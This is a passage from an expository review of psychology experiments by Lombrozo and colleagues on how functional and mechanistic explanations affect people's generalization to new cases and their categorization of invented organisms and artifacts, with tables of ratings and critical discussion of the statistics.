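| Draham, a garment | thick cloth | weaving on a double loom | protects the wearer from underbrush |
| Stranton, a device | translucent exterior | a compound, polycleristyrene | lets the parts inside run on solar power |
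| Blig, a paintbrush | firm bristles | treatment with the P7 pigment | paint inside fine cracks in wood |
| Zimb, a lamp | red LED | a red dye, polyrensedis | attracts a kind of firefly |

Participants who got the narp read that the XP2 gene causes its speckles and that the speckles attract butterflies. Later they read about two more speckled plants. Tomas are the shared-mechanism case, because the XP2 gene also causes their speckles, but the speckles provide camouflage. Laks are the shared-function case, because their speckles also attract butterflies, but a different gene causes them.

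For each new plant, participants imagined learning that narps have a very dense pattern and rated how likely the new plant was to have one too. They did the same for a high-contrast pattern and a reddish one. The ratings ran from 1 (very unlikely) to 9 (very likely), with 5 meaning neither likely nor unlikely. Lombrozo and Gwynne averaged the three ratings for each plant, so every participant had one score for the shared-function case and one for the shared-mechanism case.

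These questions have no correct answers, but people can still have reasons for their ratings. Butterflies might notice a high-contrast pattern more easily, which is a reason to expect one in laks. A gene that produces speckles may also fix their color, which is a reason to expect reddish speckles in tomas. Neither the cause nor the function helps much with some details, such as whether a flivvet's blue eyes are very small.

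### When people explain for themselves

For Experiment 1, Lombrozo and Gwynne recruited 252 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw one item. Before reading about the new cases, they answered a question that either a cause or a function would answer, such as "In a sentence, why do narps have a speckled pattern?" About three quarters (193) mentioned the function and just over a third (91) mentioned the mechanism. These figures include 32 people who mentioned both.

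Participants who gave a functional explanation rated the shared-function case 0.90 points higher than those who did not (p < 0.001), after adjusting for whether the item was an organism or an artifact. Those who gave a mechanistic explanation rated the shared-mechanism case only 0.33 points higher than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.151). Functional explanation and item type together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's shared-function ratings.

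In this analysis, someone who gave both explanations counts as having explained mechanistically. For organisms, that describes 26 of the 61 people who mentioned the mechanism. Their presence blurs the comparison, and the results look rather different among people who gave only one kind of explanation:

| Item and explanation given | People | Shared-function case | Shared-mechanism case |
|---|---|---|---|
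| Organism, function only | 65 | 5.99 | 4.80 |
| Organism, mechanism only | 35 | 4.97 | 5.62 |
| Artifact, function only | 96 | 6.39 | 6.34 |
| Artifact, mechanism only | 24 | 5.35 | 6.26 |

For organisms, people who explained only by mechanism rated the shared-mechanism case 0.82 points higher than people who explained only by function, and they rated the shared-function case 1.02 points lower. For artifacts, the gap between the groups was similar on the shared-function case, but there was almost no gap on the shared-mechanism case, which both groups rated at about 6.3.

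Perhaps people found the causes of the artifacts' features informative whichever explanation they had given. A loom that makes cloth thick probably also makes it heavy, and people can see this even if they say the cloth is thick to protect the wearer. But the difference between organisms and artifacts may also be due to chance, since Lombrozo and Gwynne found that the effect of mechanistic explanations did not depend significantly on the type of item (p = 0.148).

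People who mentioned a mechanism also rated the shared-function case lower than people who did not, averaging 5.19 against 5.99 for organisms and 5.49 against 6.39 for artifacts. Lombrozo and Gwynne report no separate test of this pattern. Judging by their standard deviations, each gap is more than two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. But this pattern overlaps heavily with the functional effect. Everyone gave at least one kind of explanation, so most of the people who mentioned a mechanism had left out the function.

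Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld later described a related pattern as a key finding. People who gave functional explanations for organisms were less likely to generalize by mechanism, averaging 4.82 against 5.62 for everyone else. The 2014 paper contains no test of this difference either. The pattern did not appear for artifacts, where the averages were 6.37 and 6.26.

Experiment 1 doesn't show whether the explanations themselves had any effect. Someone who already thinks of plants in terms of what their parts are for may mention butterflies and favor laks for that reason. Inference can also affect explanation. Vasil and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which adults expected to make later inferences from mechanisms, functions or category membership, and preferred explanations that cited the kind of information they expected to need.

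### When the experimenters choose the explanation

In Experiment 2, Lombrozo and Gwynne assigned explanations at random to 484 new participants, each of whom saw four items. For the first two items, everyone again read both the cause and the function, and then one more sentence told them why the item had its feature. Half of the participants read that narps have speckles because of the XP2 gene, and half read that narps have speckles to attract butterflies. They then rated the new cases as before:

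| Explanation supplied | Shared-function case | Shared-mechanism case |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 6.07 | 5.57 |
| Mechanistic | 5.69 | 5.67 |

People who read functional explanations rated the shared-function case 0.38 points higher than people who read mechanistic ones (p = 0.002). The gap was about the same for organisms and artifacts. Ratings of the shared-mechanism case did not differ reliably between the two groups of readers (p = 0.44).

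Random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the explanations caused the 0.38-point difference, but this is less than half the gap in Experiment 1. One sentence from an experimenter may have less effect than an explanation people think of themselves. Some of the earlier gap may also have come from habits of thought people already had.

If explanations only shifted people's confidence from mechanism to function, the shared-mechanism rating should have fallen by about 0.38 too, but it fell by 0.10.

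Experiment 2 had no group that read the facts without an explanation, so the 0.38-point difference could mean that functional explanations raised the shared-function rating, that mechanistic explanations lowered it, or both. The average shared-function rating in Experiment 1 was 5.89, almost exactly halfway between Experiment 2's averages of 5.69 and 6.07, which is weak evidence for both. But this comparison is rough, because the participants in Experiment 1 had explained the features for themselves and saw only one item.

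The effect on shared-function ratings was statistically significant and the effect on shared-mechanism ratings was not, but this doesn't establish that the first effect is larger. If functional explanations raise shared-function ratings by more than mechanistic explanations raise shared-mechanism ratings, people who read functional explanations should give a higher total rating across the two cases. They did, with 11.64 against 11.36, but Lombrozo and Gwynne do not list this difference among the significant effects in their analysis. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that explanations affect ratings of the shared-function case, and weaker evidence that mechanistic explanations have less effect than functional ones.

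### Carrying a way of explaining to new items

The second half of Experiment 2 tested whether a few explanations of one kind can put people into a lasting explanatory mode. After the first two items, participants read about two new ones and explained these themselves, answering the same kind of open question as in Experiment 1. For example, someone who had read that narps have speckles to attract butterflies might then be asked why brolligs have stripes. For about half of the participants, the new items came from the other domain (artifacts after organisms, or the reverse).

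The explanations people read influenced the ones they gave later. People who had read mechanistic explanations mentioned a mechanism in about 50% of their own explanations, compared with 34% for people who had read functional ones. People who had read functional explanations mentioned a function in about 76% of theirs, compared with 62% for those who had read mechanistic ones. Both differences were highly reliable. Even people who had just read two mechanistic explanations mentioned functions more often than mechanisms.

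The effect on ratings was smaller:

| Explanations read earlier | Shared-function case | Shared-mechanism case |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 5.97 | 5.46 |
| Mechanistic | 5.85 | 5.71 |

Both differences were in the expected direction, and the overall pattern was just significant (p = 0.04), though it accounted for only about 1% of the variance. The difference was borderline for the shared-mechanism case (p = 0.05) and not significant for the shared-function case (p = 0.32). The difference was larger on the mechanistic side than on the functional side, the reverse of the first half. Lombrozo and Gwynne describe both effects as weak. Because the same people produced both results, the reversal is another reason for caution about the asymmetry.

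Moving between organisms and artifacts did not detectably weaken the carry-over, either for the explanations people gave or for their ratings. Lombrozo and Gwynne take this as a sign that explanatory modes are not tied to one subject matter. They add that failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, and they recommend larger samples and more sensitive measures.

Other work suggests that people pick up a way of explaining from what they have just seen. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation*, review a 2010 study by Chin-Parker and Bradner, who showed people a sequence of events and then asked them to explain an ambiguous observation at the end. When the sequence looked like a system that keeps itself going, people tended to say the system had failed to perform its function. Otherwise, they tended to cite immediate causes.

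Young children can do something similar with nonliving things. Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018), in *Young children’s learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, gave four- and five-year-olds examples of one kind of explanation for five natural objects, then asked them to explain new ones. The children learned and extended mechanistic explanations as well as functional ones. Neither study measured property generalization, so they suggest that people can learn a way of explaining things but don't show how far it affects their judgments about new cases.

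### Whether one kind of generalization crowds out the other

Someone who thinks laks are probably like narps may or may not think tomas are too. Lombrozo and Gwynne tested for a trade-off between the two judgments by checking whether participants' two scores were negatively correlated.

The correlation between people's ratings of the two kinds of case was 0.046 in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2 it was 0.210 for items whose explanations the experimenters supplied and −0.042 for items that people explained themselves. Only the 0.210 is reliably different from zero, so for those items, people who rated one kind of case highly tended to rate the other highly too. Lombrozo and Gwynne conclude that mechanistic reasoning does not seem to preclude functional reasoning.

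Differences in how people use the rating scale could hide a trade-off, as with the bold and cautious people in the earlier illustration. Differences between items can also hide one. Artifacts received higher ratings than organisms in both kinds of case, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.07 for the items with supplied explanations. The rest of the correlation could reflect either scale use or a real willingness to generalize on both grounds.

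The published figures for Experiment 1 make it possible to separate organisms from artifacts. If F is a person's shared-function score and M is the same person's shared-mechanism score, then

Var((F + M)/2) = (Var(F) + Var(M) + 2 Cov(F, M)) / 4.

For organisms, the standard deviations of F, M and their average were 1.66, 1.71 and 1.06. The equation then gives a covariance of about −0.59 and a correlation of about −0.21. For artifacts, the standard deviations were 1.73, 1.72 and 1.32, which gives a correlation of about +0.17.

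The near-zero correlation in Experiment 1 seems to combine a modest trade-off for organisms with a modest tendency in the other direction for artifacts. With 126 people in each group, chance alone would produce a correlation as far from zero as −0.21 about one time in fifty. The trade-off also fits the mirror-image ratings that people gave for organisms. But Lombrozo and Gwynne did not report or predict this difference between organisms and artifacts, and it conflicts with a 2010 study they cite. In that study, Heussen found that people discounted functional explanations in favor of mechanistic ones, but only for artifacts. Heussen's participants were judging explanations rather than new cases, which may account for the conflict.

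Comparing the groups in Experiment 2 is a better test, because random assignment should spread people with different scale habits evenly between them. Supplying functional explanations raised the shared-function rating but did not change the shared-mechanism rating much. Most people do not seem to have treated the two reasons as competing, at least when an experimenter chose the explanation.

### Why mechanistic explanations might do less

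Lombrozo and Gwynne suggest two possible reasons why functional explanations had the clearer effect. One is that participants may have understood them better. Most people know something about how butterflies and flowers interact, but Lombrozo and Gwynne invented the XP2 gene and polycleristyrene, so participants had no prior knowledge of either. Someone told only that a gene causes speckles has little basis for deciding whether it also makes them dense.

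People feel they understand things less well when they think about mechanisms. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 undergraduates how well they understood how 41 devices work, including cars, staplers and ballpoint pens. Half saw pictures of the whole devices, and half saw pictures with the parts exposed. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 5.37 for the whole devices and 4.22 for those with exposed parts, and 40 of the 41 devices were rated higher when shown whole. In a second experiment without pictures, people rated their understanding lower after answering true-or-false questions about mechanisms than after answering questions about functions.

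This result gives some support to the idea that mechanistic explanations left participants less sure of themselves. But Zemla and Corral measured how well people feel they understand familiar devices, and did not ask anyone to generalize. Feeling that you don't understand a stapler's spring is also different from having no information about an imaginary gene. Repeating the experiments with mechanisms that people know well would be the more direct test, and Lombrozo and Gwynne recommend matching the two kinds of explanation for familiarity and plausibility. Familiarity may matter, since mechanistic explanations had the clearer effect on children's judgments when the mechanism was as familiar as sticky tape.

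The other reason Lombrozo and Gwynne suggest is that the mechanistic explanations added almost nothing to what participants had already read. A thing's immediate cause nearly always helps to explain it, so anyone who reads that the XP2 gene causes the speckles already has a mechanistic explanation. A feature's useful effect does not always explain it. Noses hold up glasses, for example, but that is not why we have noses. Reading that narps have speckles to attract butterflies therefore tells people something new, that the attraction is a reason for the speckles and not just a side effect. Lombrozo and Carey found that adults accept a functional explanation only when the function helped bring the feature about, which makes it plausible that people draw this distinction.

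The wording of the items weakens this argument, however. People had already read in the descriptions of slives, brolligs and drahams that the feature had an important function. The descriptions of the new cases also mentioned functions, with the speckles of tomas having a different function from those of narps, and the speckles of laks having the function of attracting butterflies "as it does for narps". So by the time people had rated both new plants, everyone had information that butterflies were more than a side effect, whichever explanation they had read. The argument works better for Experiment 1, where giving a functional explanation could show that a person regarded the function as the reason, while mentioning the gene might only mean repeating a fact from the page.

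A third possibility comes from *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2018), which proposes that people find a functional explanation convincing when a feature's form suits its function, as a kangaroo's long tail suits balance. Its five studies, with 843 participants, also found that people relied less on mechanistic considerations when they had information about function. Everyone in Lombrozo and Gwynne's experiments had such information, which may have made them all pay less attention to genes and dyes, and one sentence about the XP2 gene might not have been enough to reverse this. But Liquin and Lombrozo's participants were evaluating explanations, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens when people judge new cases.

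### Whether people think in functions by default

The participants' general preference for functions may come from something broader than the items in these experiments. Children's readiness to see a purpose in rocks seems to be part of a wider habit, since Kelemen (1999) found that preschoolers tend to attribute functions to all kinds of objects, including clocks, tigers and clouds. She calls this promiscuous teleology and suggests that it grows out of children's knowledge of intentions.

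Traces of the habit seem to persist in adults. According to Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, adults are more willing to accept scientifically unwarranted functional explanations, such as "water condenses to moisten the air," when they must answer quickly or are less reflective. People with Alzheimer's disease show the same tendency. Kelemen and her colleagues argue that functional thinking may be a default that people never fully lose, and that it returns when they lack the time or mental resources to override it.

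Lombrozo and Gwynne's participants behaved as this view would predict in some respects. They gave more functional than mechanistic explanations for both organisms and artifacts. In Experiment 1, they also rated the shared-function case higher than the shared-mechanism case for organisms (5.61 versus 5.06 on average). For artifacts, the corresponding averages of 6.17 and 6.35 did not differ reliably. If functional thinking grew out of thinking about intentions, one might expect the preference to be at least as strong for artifacts, since people make those on purpose.

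A default alone would not explain why functional explanations have more effect than mechanistic ones, and it might even predict the opposite. People already thinking about butterflies should learn little from an explanation that mentions butterflies, whereas an explanation that mentions a gene should draw them away from their usual habit. This could have happened in Experiment 2 if mechanistic explanations lowered the shared-function rating. A group given no explanation would have helped to settle the question.

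The preference for giving functional explanations may also reflect how people understood the question. Zemla and Corral describe a study in which Joo, Yousif and Keil asked people what someone asking a why-question really wants to know. For artifacts, people thought the questioner wanted to know about function. For nonliving natural things, they preferred readings unrelated to function, and for animals, their answers were mixed.

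Lombrozo and Gwynne found roughly the same pattern. Their participants mentioned mechanisms for about half of the organisms and only a quarter of the artifacts. Someone who answers "because it protects the wearer" may therefore be trying to be helpful, and may consider the loom an equally good explanation. If so, the answers are a poor measure of how people habitually think, which makes it more surprising that the functional answers predicted people's ratings at all.

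Lombrozo and Gwynne draw no strong conclusions from any of these preferences. No one can write a functional and a mechanistic explanation that match in every other respect, so a general preference for one could come from the particular butterflies and genes in the experiment. Lombrozo and Gwynne put more weight on whether each kind of explanation goes with the matching kind of generalization.

### Whether people were just being obliging

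Participants sometimes guess what an experimenter hopes to find and behave accordingly. Someone who has just read that narps have speckles "to attract butterflies" could easily guess that the experimenters want a high rating for laks. Lombrozo and Gwynne reply that participants who were trying to please would also have given tomas a high rating after reading the mechanistic explanation about the XP2 gene. Mechanistic explanations had little effect in the first half of Experiment 2, so Lombrozo and Gwynne think compliance is unlikely to explain the functional effect.

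The reply has some merit, but it assumes that both hints were equally easy to notice. Lombrozo and Gwynne suggest that the sentence about the gene only repeated what participants had just read. If so, participants may not have noticed it as a hint, and the sentence about butterflies would have stood out more, both as an explanation and as a clue to what the experimenters wanted. The reply also depends on the asymmetry being real, and the second half of Experiment 2 casts some doubt on that.

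Experiment 1 is less open to the objection because nobody suggested an explanation to the participants, though they could still have tried to make their ratings consistent with their own answers. Participants are less likely to have been trying to please the experimenters in the second half of Experiment 2, where the effect carried over from one set of items to another, and sometimes from garments to reptiles, but the effects there were also the smallest.

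### How far the results reach

Eight is a small number of items, and each participant in Experiment 1 saw only one. Lombrozo and Gwynne say that a handful of items cannot represent a whole domain, so they hesitate to draw conclusions about organisms or artifacts in general. Their statistical tests also treat participants, but not items, as a sample from a larger population. A small p-value is therefore a reason to expect the same result from other people who read about narps and drahams, but a much weaker reason to expect it with eight other items.

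The participants were American internet users with an average age of about 30. Lombrozo and Gwynne excluded 36 people from Experiment 1, most of them for failing a check on whether they had read the instructions. They excluded 224 from Experiment 2, nearly a third of those who took part. Of these, 128 had left a rating or an explanation blank, 49 had received faulty materials through an experimenter's error, and 47 had failed the check. There are good reasons for each exclusion, but they could distort the comparison if, say, one kind of explanation made people more likely to skip a question. Lombrozo and Gwynne do not report how many people they excluded from each group.

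The average ratings were also close to the middle of the scale. The highest group average in the first half of Experiment 2 was 6.30 on a scale where 5 is neutral, and it came from people who read functional explanations and rated the shared-function case for artifacts. People evidently saw a shared function or a shared cause as a slight reason to expect another similarity, and the type of explanation they read made that reason a little stronger or weaker.

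As of 2026 there seems to be no published direct replication of these experiments with adults. The nearest extension is Vasil and colleagues' study of children. Some evidence from a different kind of task supports the same conclusion. In a 2013 study by Vasilyeva and Coley, adults learned, for example, that ducks have a certain substance, and suggested what else might have it. People who thought that it protected ducks from the cold, or that birds in general have it, tended to suggest other birds. People who thought that ducks got it from their food tended to suggest things connected with ducks in nature, such as the plants and insects they eat.

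In this study, mechanistic explanations did predict where people looked. One reason may be that everybody understands the mechanism of getting something from food, which would fit Lombrozo and Gwynne's suggestion about understanding. But the participants came up with their own explanations, as in Experiment 1, so the results don't establish that the explanations changed their guesses. Vasilyeva and Coley also had no controlled pairs like tomas and laks, so a person who suggests other birds could be relying on what the substance is for or on how much birds resemble each other.

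## How the explanation changes what counts as the same kind of thing

In the narp experiments, the new plants already had their own names, tomas and laks, so participants only had to judge which details of the speckles these plants shared with narps. Someone who finds an unfamiliar plant in a field usually has to decide first what kind of plant it is, and much of what they expect of it depends on that decision. In *Explanation and categorization*, Lombrozo tested whether the way people explain a feature affects this decision.

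One of her examples was the holing, an invented flower. Holings typically have brom compounds in their stems, and these compounds usually make them bend over as they grow. The bend lets their pollen brush against the fur of field mice, which spread it to neighboring areas. Students then considered two flowers, one that bends but has no brom compounds, and one that has brom compounds but doesn't bend. Each flower has one of the two typical features, so counting features doesn't show which is more likely to be a holing.

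### Why causes usually count for more

Earlier research suggested that most people would choose the flower with the compounds. The psychologist Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues had found a "causal status effect": other things being equal, people give a feature more weight in deciding what something is if it causes the thing's other features. *The Role of Causal Status versus Inter-Feature Links in Feature Weighting* (Marsh and Ahn, 2006) gives the example of Roobans, imaginary animals that eat sweet fruit. The fruit tends to give them sticky feet, which help them climb trees. Of the animals that lacked just one of these features, people thought the one that didn't eat sweet fruit was least likely to be a Rooban, and the one that didn't climb trees was most likely.

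Marsh and Ahn attribute the effect to people's belief that each kind of thing has an essence, an underlying nature that produces its other features. A missing cause suggests a different essence, while a missing effect may only mean that something prevented it. For example, a creature that flies without wings seems to work quite differently from a bird, but one that has wings and can't fly could still be a bird, such as a penguin.

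Bob Rehder, who invented the kehoe ants, proposed instead that people look at whether a thing's features fit together as the causal story leads them to expect. On this view, an animal that has no wings and doesn't fly makes sense. Marsh and Ahn object that a Chihuahua fits this description but is a very poor example of a bird. They suspected that Rehder's results came from his wording, because his materials called every missing feature "normal", which made an ant with no typical features sound like a normal ant. When they used this wording for a category whose features formed a causal chain, students gave an average rating of 71.0 to an item with none of the typical features and 85.3 to an item with all of them. When Marsh and Ahn replaced "normal" with the opposite of each typical feature, the ratings were 7.1 and 91.3, and the causal status effect appeared.

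The result may not depend on wording alone. Mayrhofer and Rothe argue in *Causal Status meets Coherence* that it depends on what the causal story explains. They taught students in Göttingen about kehoe ants or a kind of star. The causal links were always the same, but the linked features were typical of the kind for some students and unusual for others. When the links explained typical features, having the cause raised an item's rating by 2.83 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and having one of the effects raised it by 1.37. When the links explained unusual features, students gave an item whose features were all unusual an average rating of 9.6, presumably because they now knew how a true member could look so odd.

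Jameson and Gentner (2008), in *Causal Status and Explanatory Goodness in Categorization*, also found that the size of the causal status effect depends on how well the causes explain. If causes count for more because they explain things, a different kind of explanation might make something else count for more.

### Two ways to explain a bend

In Lombrozo's first experiment, 96 Berkeley students each read about one of eight invented kinds. Four were organisms, like the holing, and four were artifacts, such as a mug with a removable handle and a refrigerator that turns off in cold weather. The students read both the cause and the function of a feature, answered a question such as "Why do holings typically bend over?", and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each of two new items was to belong to the kind.

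Sixty-five students mentioned only the cause, 30 mentioned the function, and one gave an answer that the coders could not classify. More than half of the 30 also mentioned the cause, so mentioning the function did not necessarily mean ignoring the mechanism.

In the second experiment, with 192 students, Lombrozo influenced the explanations. She left the function out of the description and asked everyone why the items have the feature. She then also asked half of the students what purpose the feature might serve. Of these students, 81% gave a function, while 97% of the others explained the feature by its cause.

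The table shows average ratings for the two experiments, combining organisms and artifacts:

| Group | Item with only the cause | Item with only the effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, mechanistic explanation | 56 | 42 | +14 |
| Experiment 1, functional explanation | 42 | 57 | −15 |
| Experiment 2, no question about purpose | 56 | 41 | +15 |
| Experiment 2, question about purpose | 51 | 52 | −1 |

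In Experiment 1, students who explained by mechanism showed the causal status effect, and those who explained by function showed its reverse. The difference between the groups was reliable (p < 0.01) and about as large for artifacts as for organisms. When students had to choose which item was more likely to belong, about 62% of mechanistic explainers and 47% of functional explainers chose the item with the cause, but this difference was not reliable (p = 0.17). These percentages come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives higher ones, but the published test statistic fits the table.

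In Experiment 2, the question about purpose removed the causal status effect but did not reverse it. The difference between the groups was again reliable (p < 0.01), and this time so was the difference in their choices. Of the students who had not read the question, 71% chose the item with the cause, compared with 55% of those who had. Lombrozo expected a weaker effect here because students could only guess at the functions. The gap changed much more for artifacts (from +19 to −6) than for organisms (from +10 to +4), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

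Neither experiment is decisive by itself. In Experiment 1 everyone knew the same facts, but students who already thought the bend was important may have mentioned pollination for that reason. Experiment 2 avoided this problem by assigning the question at random, but the two groups no longer had the same information, because students who read the question had just thought of a purpose and most of the others probably had not. Lombrozo and Gwynne later avoided both problems, but they didn't ask whether something belonged to a kind.

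Lombrozo also tested whether the explanations went with different beliefs about what each feature predicts. She asked students how likely a flower with brom compounds is to bend, and how likely a flower that bends is to have brom compounds. In Experiment 1, mechanistic explainers rated the inference from cause to effect 10 points more probable than the reverse, while functional explainers rated it 2 points less probable. In Experiment 2, students who had not read the question about purpose rated the inference from cause to effect 14 points more probable than the reverse, and the difference was 5 points for those who had.

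So students who relied more on the bend to identify a holing also tended to find the bend relatively more informative about the rest of the flower. Both group differences were reliable, but they were smaller than the differences in the membership ratings (12 and 9 points, compared with 29 and 16). Students also answered the prediction questions after the membership questions, so some may have been trying to make their answers consistent.

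Ahn proposed a way to fit functions into the causal status effect. In a 1998 study, she found that people who accept that mirrors are made of glass because they reflect an image also tend to rely more on functions when they classify things, perhaps because they regard the function as the deeper cause. Lombrozo replies that glass makes a mirror reflect in a quite different sense from the one in which reflecting explains why a mirror is made of glass. Both relations hold for the same mirror, and which one is useful depends on the question.

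It is unclear what experiment could settle this, because a functional explanation that satisfies Wright's condition always cites an effect that helped produce the feature. Either way, students who had read the same facts about holings classified the flowers differently depending on how they explained the bend.

### Why a function makes a feature a better sign of the kind

In 1770, the naturalist Joseph Banks identified an Australian animal as a kind of opossum, largely because it had a pouch for carrying its young, as American opossums do. The two animals are only distantly related. Lombrozo and Rehder (2012), in *Functions in biological kind classification*, begin with this mistake and ask whether people generally treat features with functions as better signs of a living thing's kind.

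Earlier research gave Lombrozo and Rehder reason for doubt. In a 1989 study they describe, adults judged that being able to roll matters more to being a tire than being made of rubber does, but that having the right chromosomes matters more to being a female goat than giving milk does. These comparisons involve different features, though, which differ in many ways besides whether they have a function. Lombrozo and Rehder therefore used the same feature and varied whether it had a function.

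Lombrozo and Rehder's first experiment had 80 online participants, who read about Sacramento Ants, Albany Ferns and Rwandan Marmots, all invented kinds with four typical features each. Some participants read that the ants' red color hides them from predators, and others read that it neither helps nor hurts them. Participants then rated how likely an ant was to be a Sacramento Ant if it had every typical feature but one. Lombrozo and Rehder reversed these ratings, so that higher scores on a scale from 1 to 9 meant the missing feature was more important. Features with a function averaged 7.02, and features without one averaged 5.45.

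Participants also thought that features with a function were more likely to result from evolution and to be found in future members of the kind. They estimated that 86 out of 100 members have a feature with a function, compared with 77 for a feature without one.

The estimates of frequency could explain part of the result. In Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *A Context-Dependent Bayesian Account for Causal-Based Categorization*, people's judgments of membership fitted Bayes' rule:

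P(kind | features) = P(features | kind) × P(kind) / P(features).

The rule depends on how common the features are outside the kind as well as inside it, so it also handles the Chihuahua case. In the first experiment, with 24 people, some participants rated how much one would expect a case with neither the cause nor the effect, given that one causes the other. Their average was 4.83 out of 7. Others rated how far such a case belongs to the kind, and their average was only 3.08. Lacking both features fits the causal relationship, but so many other things lack both that their absence is poor evidence of membership.

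We can apply the rule roughly to the Sacramento Ants. In a later experiment, Lombrozo and Rehder's participants estimated that about 48 out of 100 ants of other kinds have any given feature, whether or not the feature had a function. If 86% of Sacramento Ants and 48% of other ants are red, then finding that an ant isn't red multiplies the odds that it is a Sacramento Ant by 0.14/0.52, or about 0.27. If only 77% of Sacramento Ants are red, it multiplies them by 0.23/0.52, or about 0.44. Someone who started with even odds should end up at 21% in the first case and 31% in the second. So it is reasonable to rely more on a feature with a function if functions do make features more common within a kind.

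Lombrozo and Rehder then ran four more experiments in which they told participants some of the things that people had been inferring from the function. The more they specified, the less the function mattered:

| What participants read about each feature | Participants | Extra importance of a feature with a function |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 80 | 1.57 |
| Whether it evolved or arose recently | 60 | 0.77 |
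| That it arose recently, and how common it is now | 60 | 0.32 |
| That it arose recently, and whether it will last | 84 | 0.43 |
| That it arose recently, how common it is now, and whether it will last | 168 | 0.20 |

The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. The last difference was reliable (p < 0.01) but small on a nine-point scale. Lombrozo and Rehder conclude that people rely on features with functions mainly because they expect such features to stay with a kind over time.

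People seem to hold this expectation even when given a reason not to. Some participants read that Rwandan Marmots have oily fur because earthquakes have brought oil and tar to the surface, that the earthquakes are temporary, and that future marmots will not have oily fur. They still thought oily fur was more likely to last if it kept the marmots warm than if it did nothing for them. Lombrozo and Rehder attribute this to the mistaken belief that natural selection will preserve a feature after its cause has gone, just because the feature is useful. Someone who generalizes by function can therefore be wrong about the future of a single kind, as well as about other kinds.

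These results also limit what we can conclude from the holings. People mostly reject functional explanations when the function did not help bring the feature about. So if functions mattered only because they allow functional explanations, an evolved function should have counted for more than the sum of the separate effects of having a function and having evolved. Lombrozo and Rehder found no such extra effect, and they regard this as some evidence against this idea. But failing to find an interaction is weak evidence, and nobody asked these participants to explain anything. Explaining a feature by its function may still add something to what people already infer from the function.

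### From the kind to its other properties

Deciding what kind of thing something is matters for generalization because people usually extend what they know about a kind to its members. The following numbers are invented, except for the membership ratings, which come from Lombrozo's first experiment. Suppose that 90% of holings are poisonous to sheep and 20% of other flowers are. If P is the probability that a flower is a holing, then the probability that it is poisonous is

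0.9P + 0.2(1 − P) = 0.2 + 0.7P.

| Explanation of the bend | Flower with only the compounds | Flower with only the bend |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Functional | 0.49 | 0.60 |

A farmer who explains the bend by brom compounds would worry more about poison in the flower with the compounds, while one who explains it by pollination would worry more about poison in the flower that bends. Yet neither has explained the poison, and nothing suggests that it is related to the bend. In the narp experiments, explaining the speckles affected judgments about the speckles. If explanations also change which things people group together, explaining one feature can affect judgments about properties that nobody has tried to explain. It can also spread a mistake. Anyone who accepted Banks's classification would have had a reason to expect the Australian animal to resemble American opossums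 in ways unrelated to pouches.

Nobody has tested this last step with holings, because Lombrozo did not ask students about further properties. The effect may also be smaller for familiar things. Lombrozo suggests that explanations might actively shape people's idea of the kind, or might only be a clue to which features go together in the world. If they are only a clue, they should influence classification most when people have few other clues, as with invented flowers. A farmer who has known a flower for years would then have less reason to change her mind about what it is because of how she explains its bend.

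## When explanations guide generalization more strongly

How strongly an explanation guides generalization may also depend on what people expect to use it for, how old they are, and whether they find it convincing.

### The inference someone expects to make

In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) ran three experiments to test whether people rate an explanation higher when it has more contextual utility, which is how much it helps with the inferences someone expects to make in the task at hand. They introduce the idea with Ana and Bob, who both study marsupials. Ana wants to diagnose the animals' illnesses, and Bob wants to know how they have adapted to their surroundings. If they ask why kangaroos have long tails, an answer about genes may be more useful to Ana, and one about balance may be more useful to Bob.

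In Experiment 1, 412 American adults read about 16 invented organisms and artifacts. Glentas, for example, are ocean microorganisms with light-seeking photoreceptors. These make glentas rise to the surface by day, which helps them replenish their oxygen. Participants then read a question, such as why one glenta rises to the surface during the day, and one of four answers:

- mechanistic (its photoreceptors make it rise)
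- functional (rising helps it replenish its oxygen)
- categorical (it's a glenta, and glentas rise)
- circular (some things rise)

They rated how good the answer was from 1 to 9, with instructions to judge its quality and not its truth.

The groups differed in what they expected to do next. One group expected to guess whether a new thing had the same feature from information about its causes, another from information about its functions, and another from information about what kind of thing it was. After each rating, these participants made a guess of the promised type, which kept the task in mind. A fourth group only rated explanations. The average ratings were:

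| Explanation | Expecting to use causes | Expecting to use functions | Expecting to use categories | No further task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 7.44 | 6.64 | 7.46 | 6.76 |
| Functional | 6.57 | 7.49 | 7.27 | 7.22 |
| Categorical | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.03 | 3.04 |

The matching task raised ratings by 0.39 points for mechanistic explanations, 0.57 for functional ones and 0.45 for categorical ones, compared with the average for the other two guessing tasks. All three differences were reliable. Mechanistic explanations were rated just as highly by people who expected to use categories. *Contextual Utility Affects Explanation Evaluation*, the supplement to the paper, suggests this is because people associate belonging to a kind with having the causes typical of that kind.

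These effects are small. Partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside, was 0.04 for the interaction between explanation type and task, and 0.77 for explanation type alone. The second figure is high mainly because people disliked the circular and categorical answers.

The task might also have changed what people thought the question was asking. Someone who asks why a refrigerator lowers its temperature could be wondering why it does this instead of nothing, or instead of sounding an alarm. In Experiment 2, the questions therefore spelled out the alternative ("as opposed to not lowering its temperature"). Another 496 adults played a museum assistant working out how to group new exhibits, what produces their features, or what those features are for. The matching task again raised ratings of mechanistic and functional explanations, but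 the effect was weaker overall (partial eta squared 0.024) and was not reliable for categorical explanations. Vasilyeva and colleagues excluded a further 317 people who failed a memory check, so these results come from the more attentive three fifths of participants.

### Usefulness or attention

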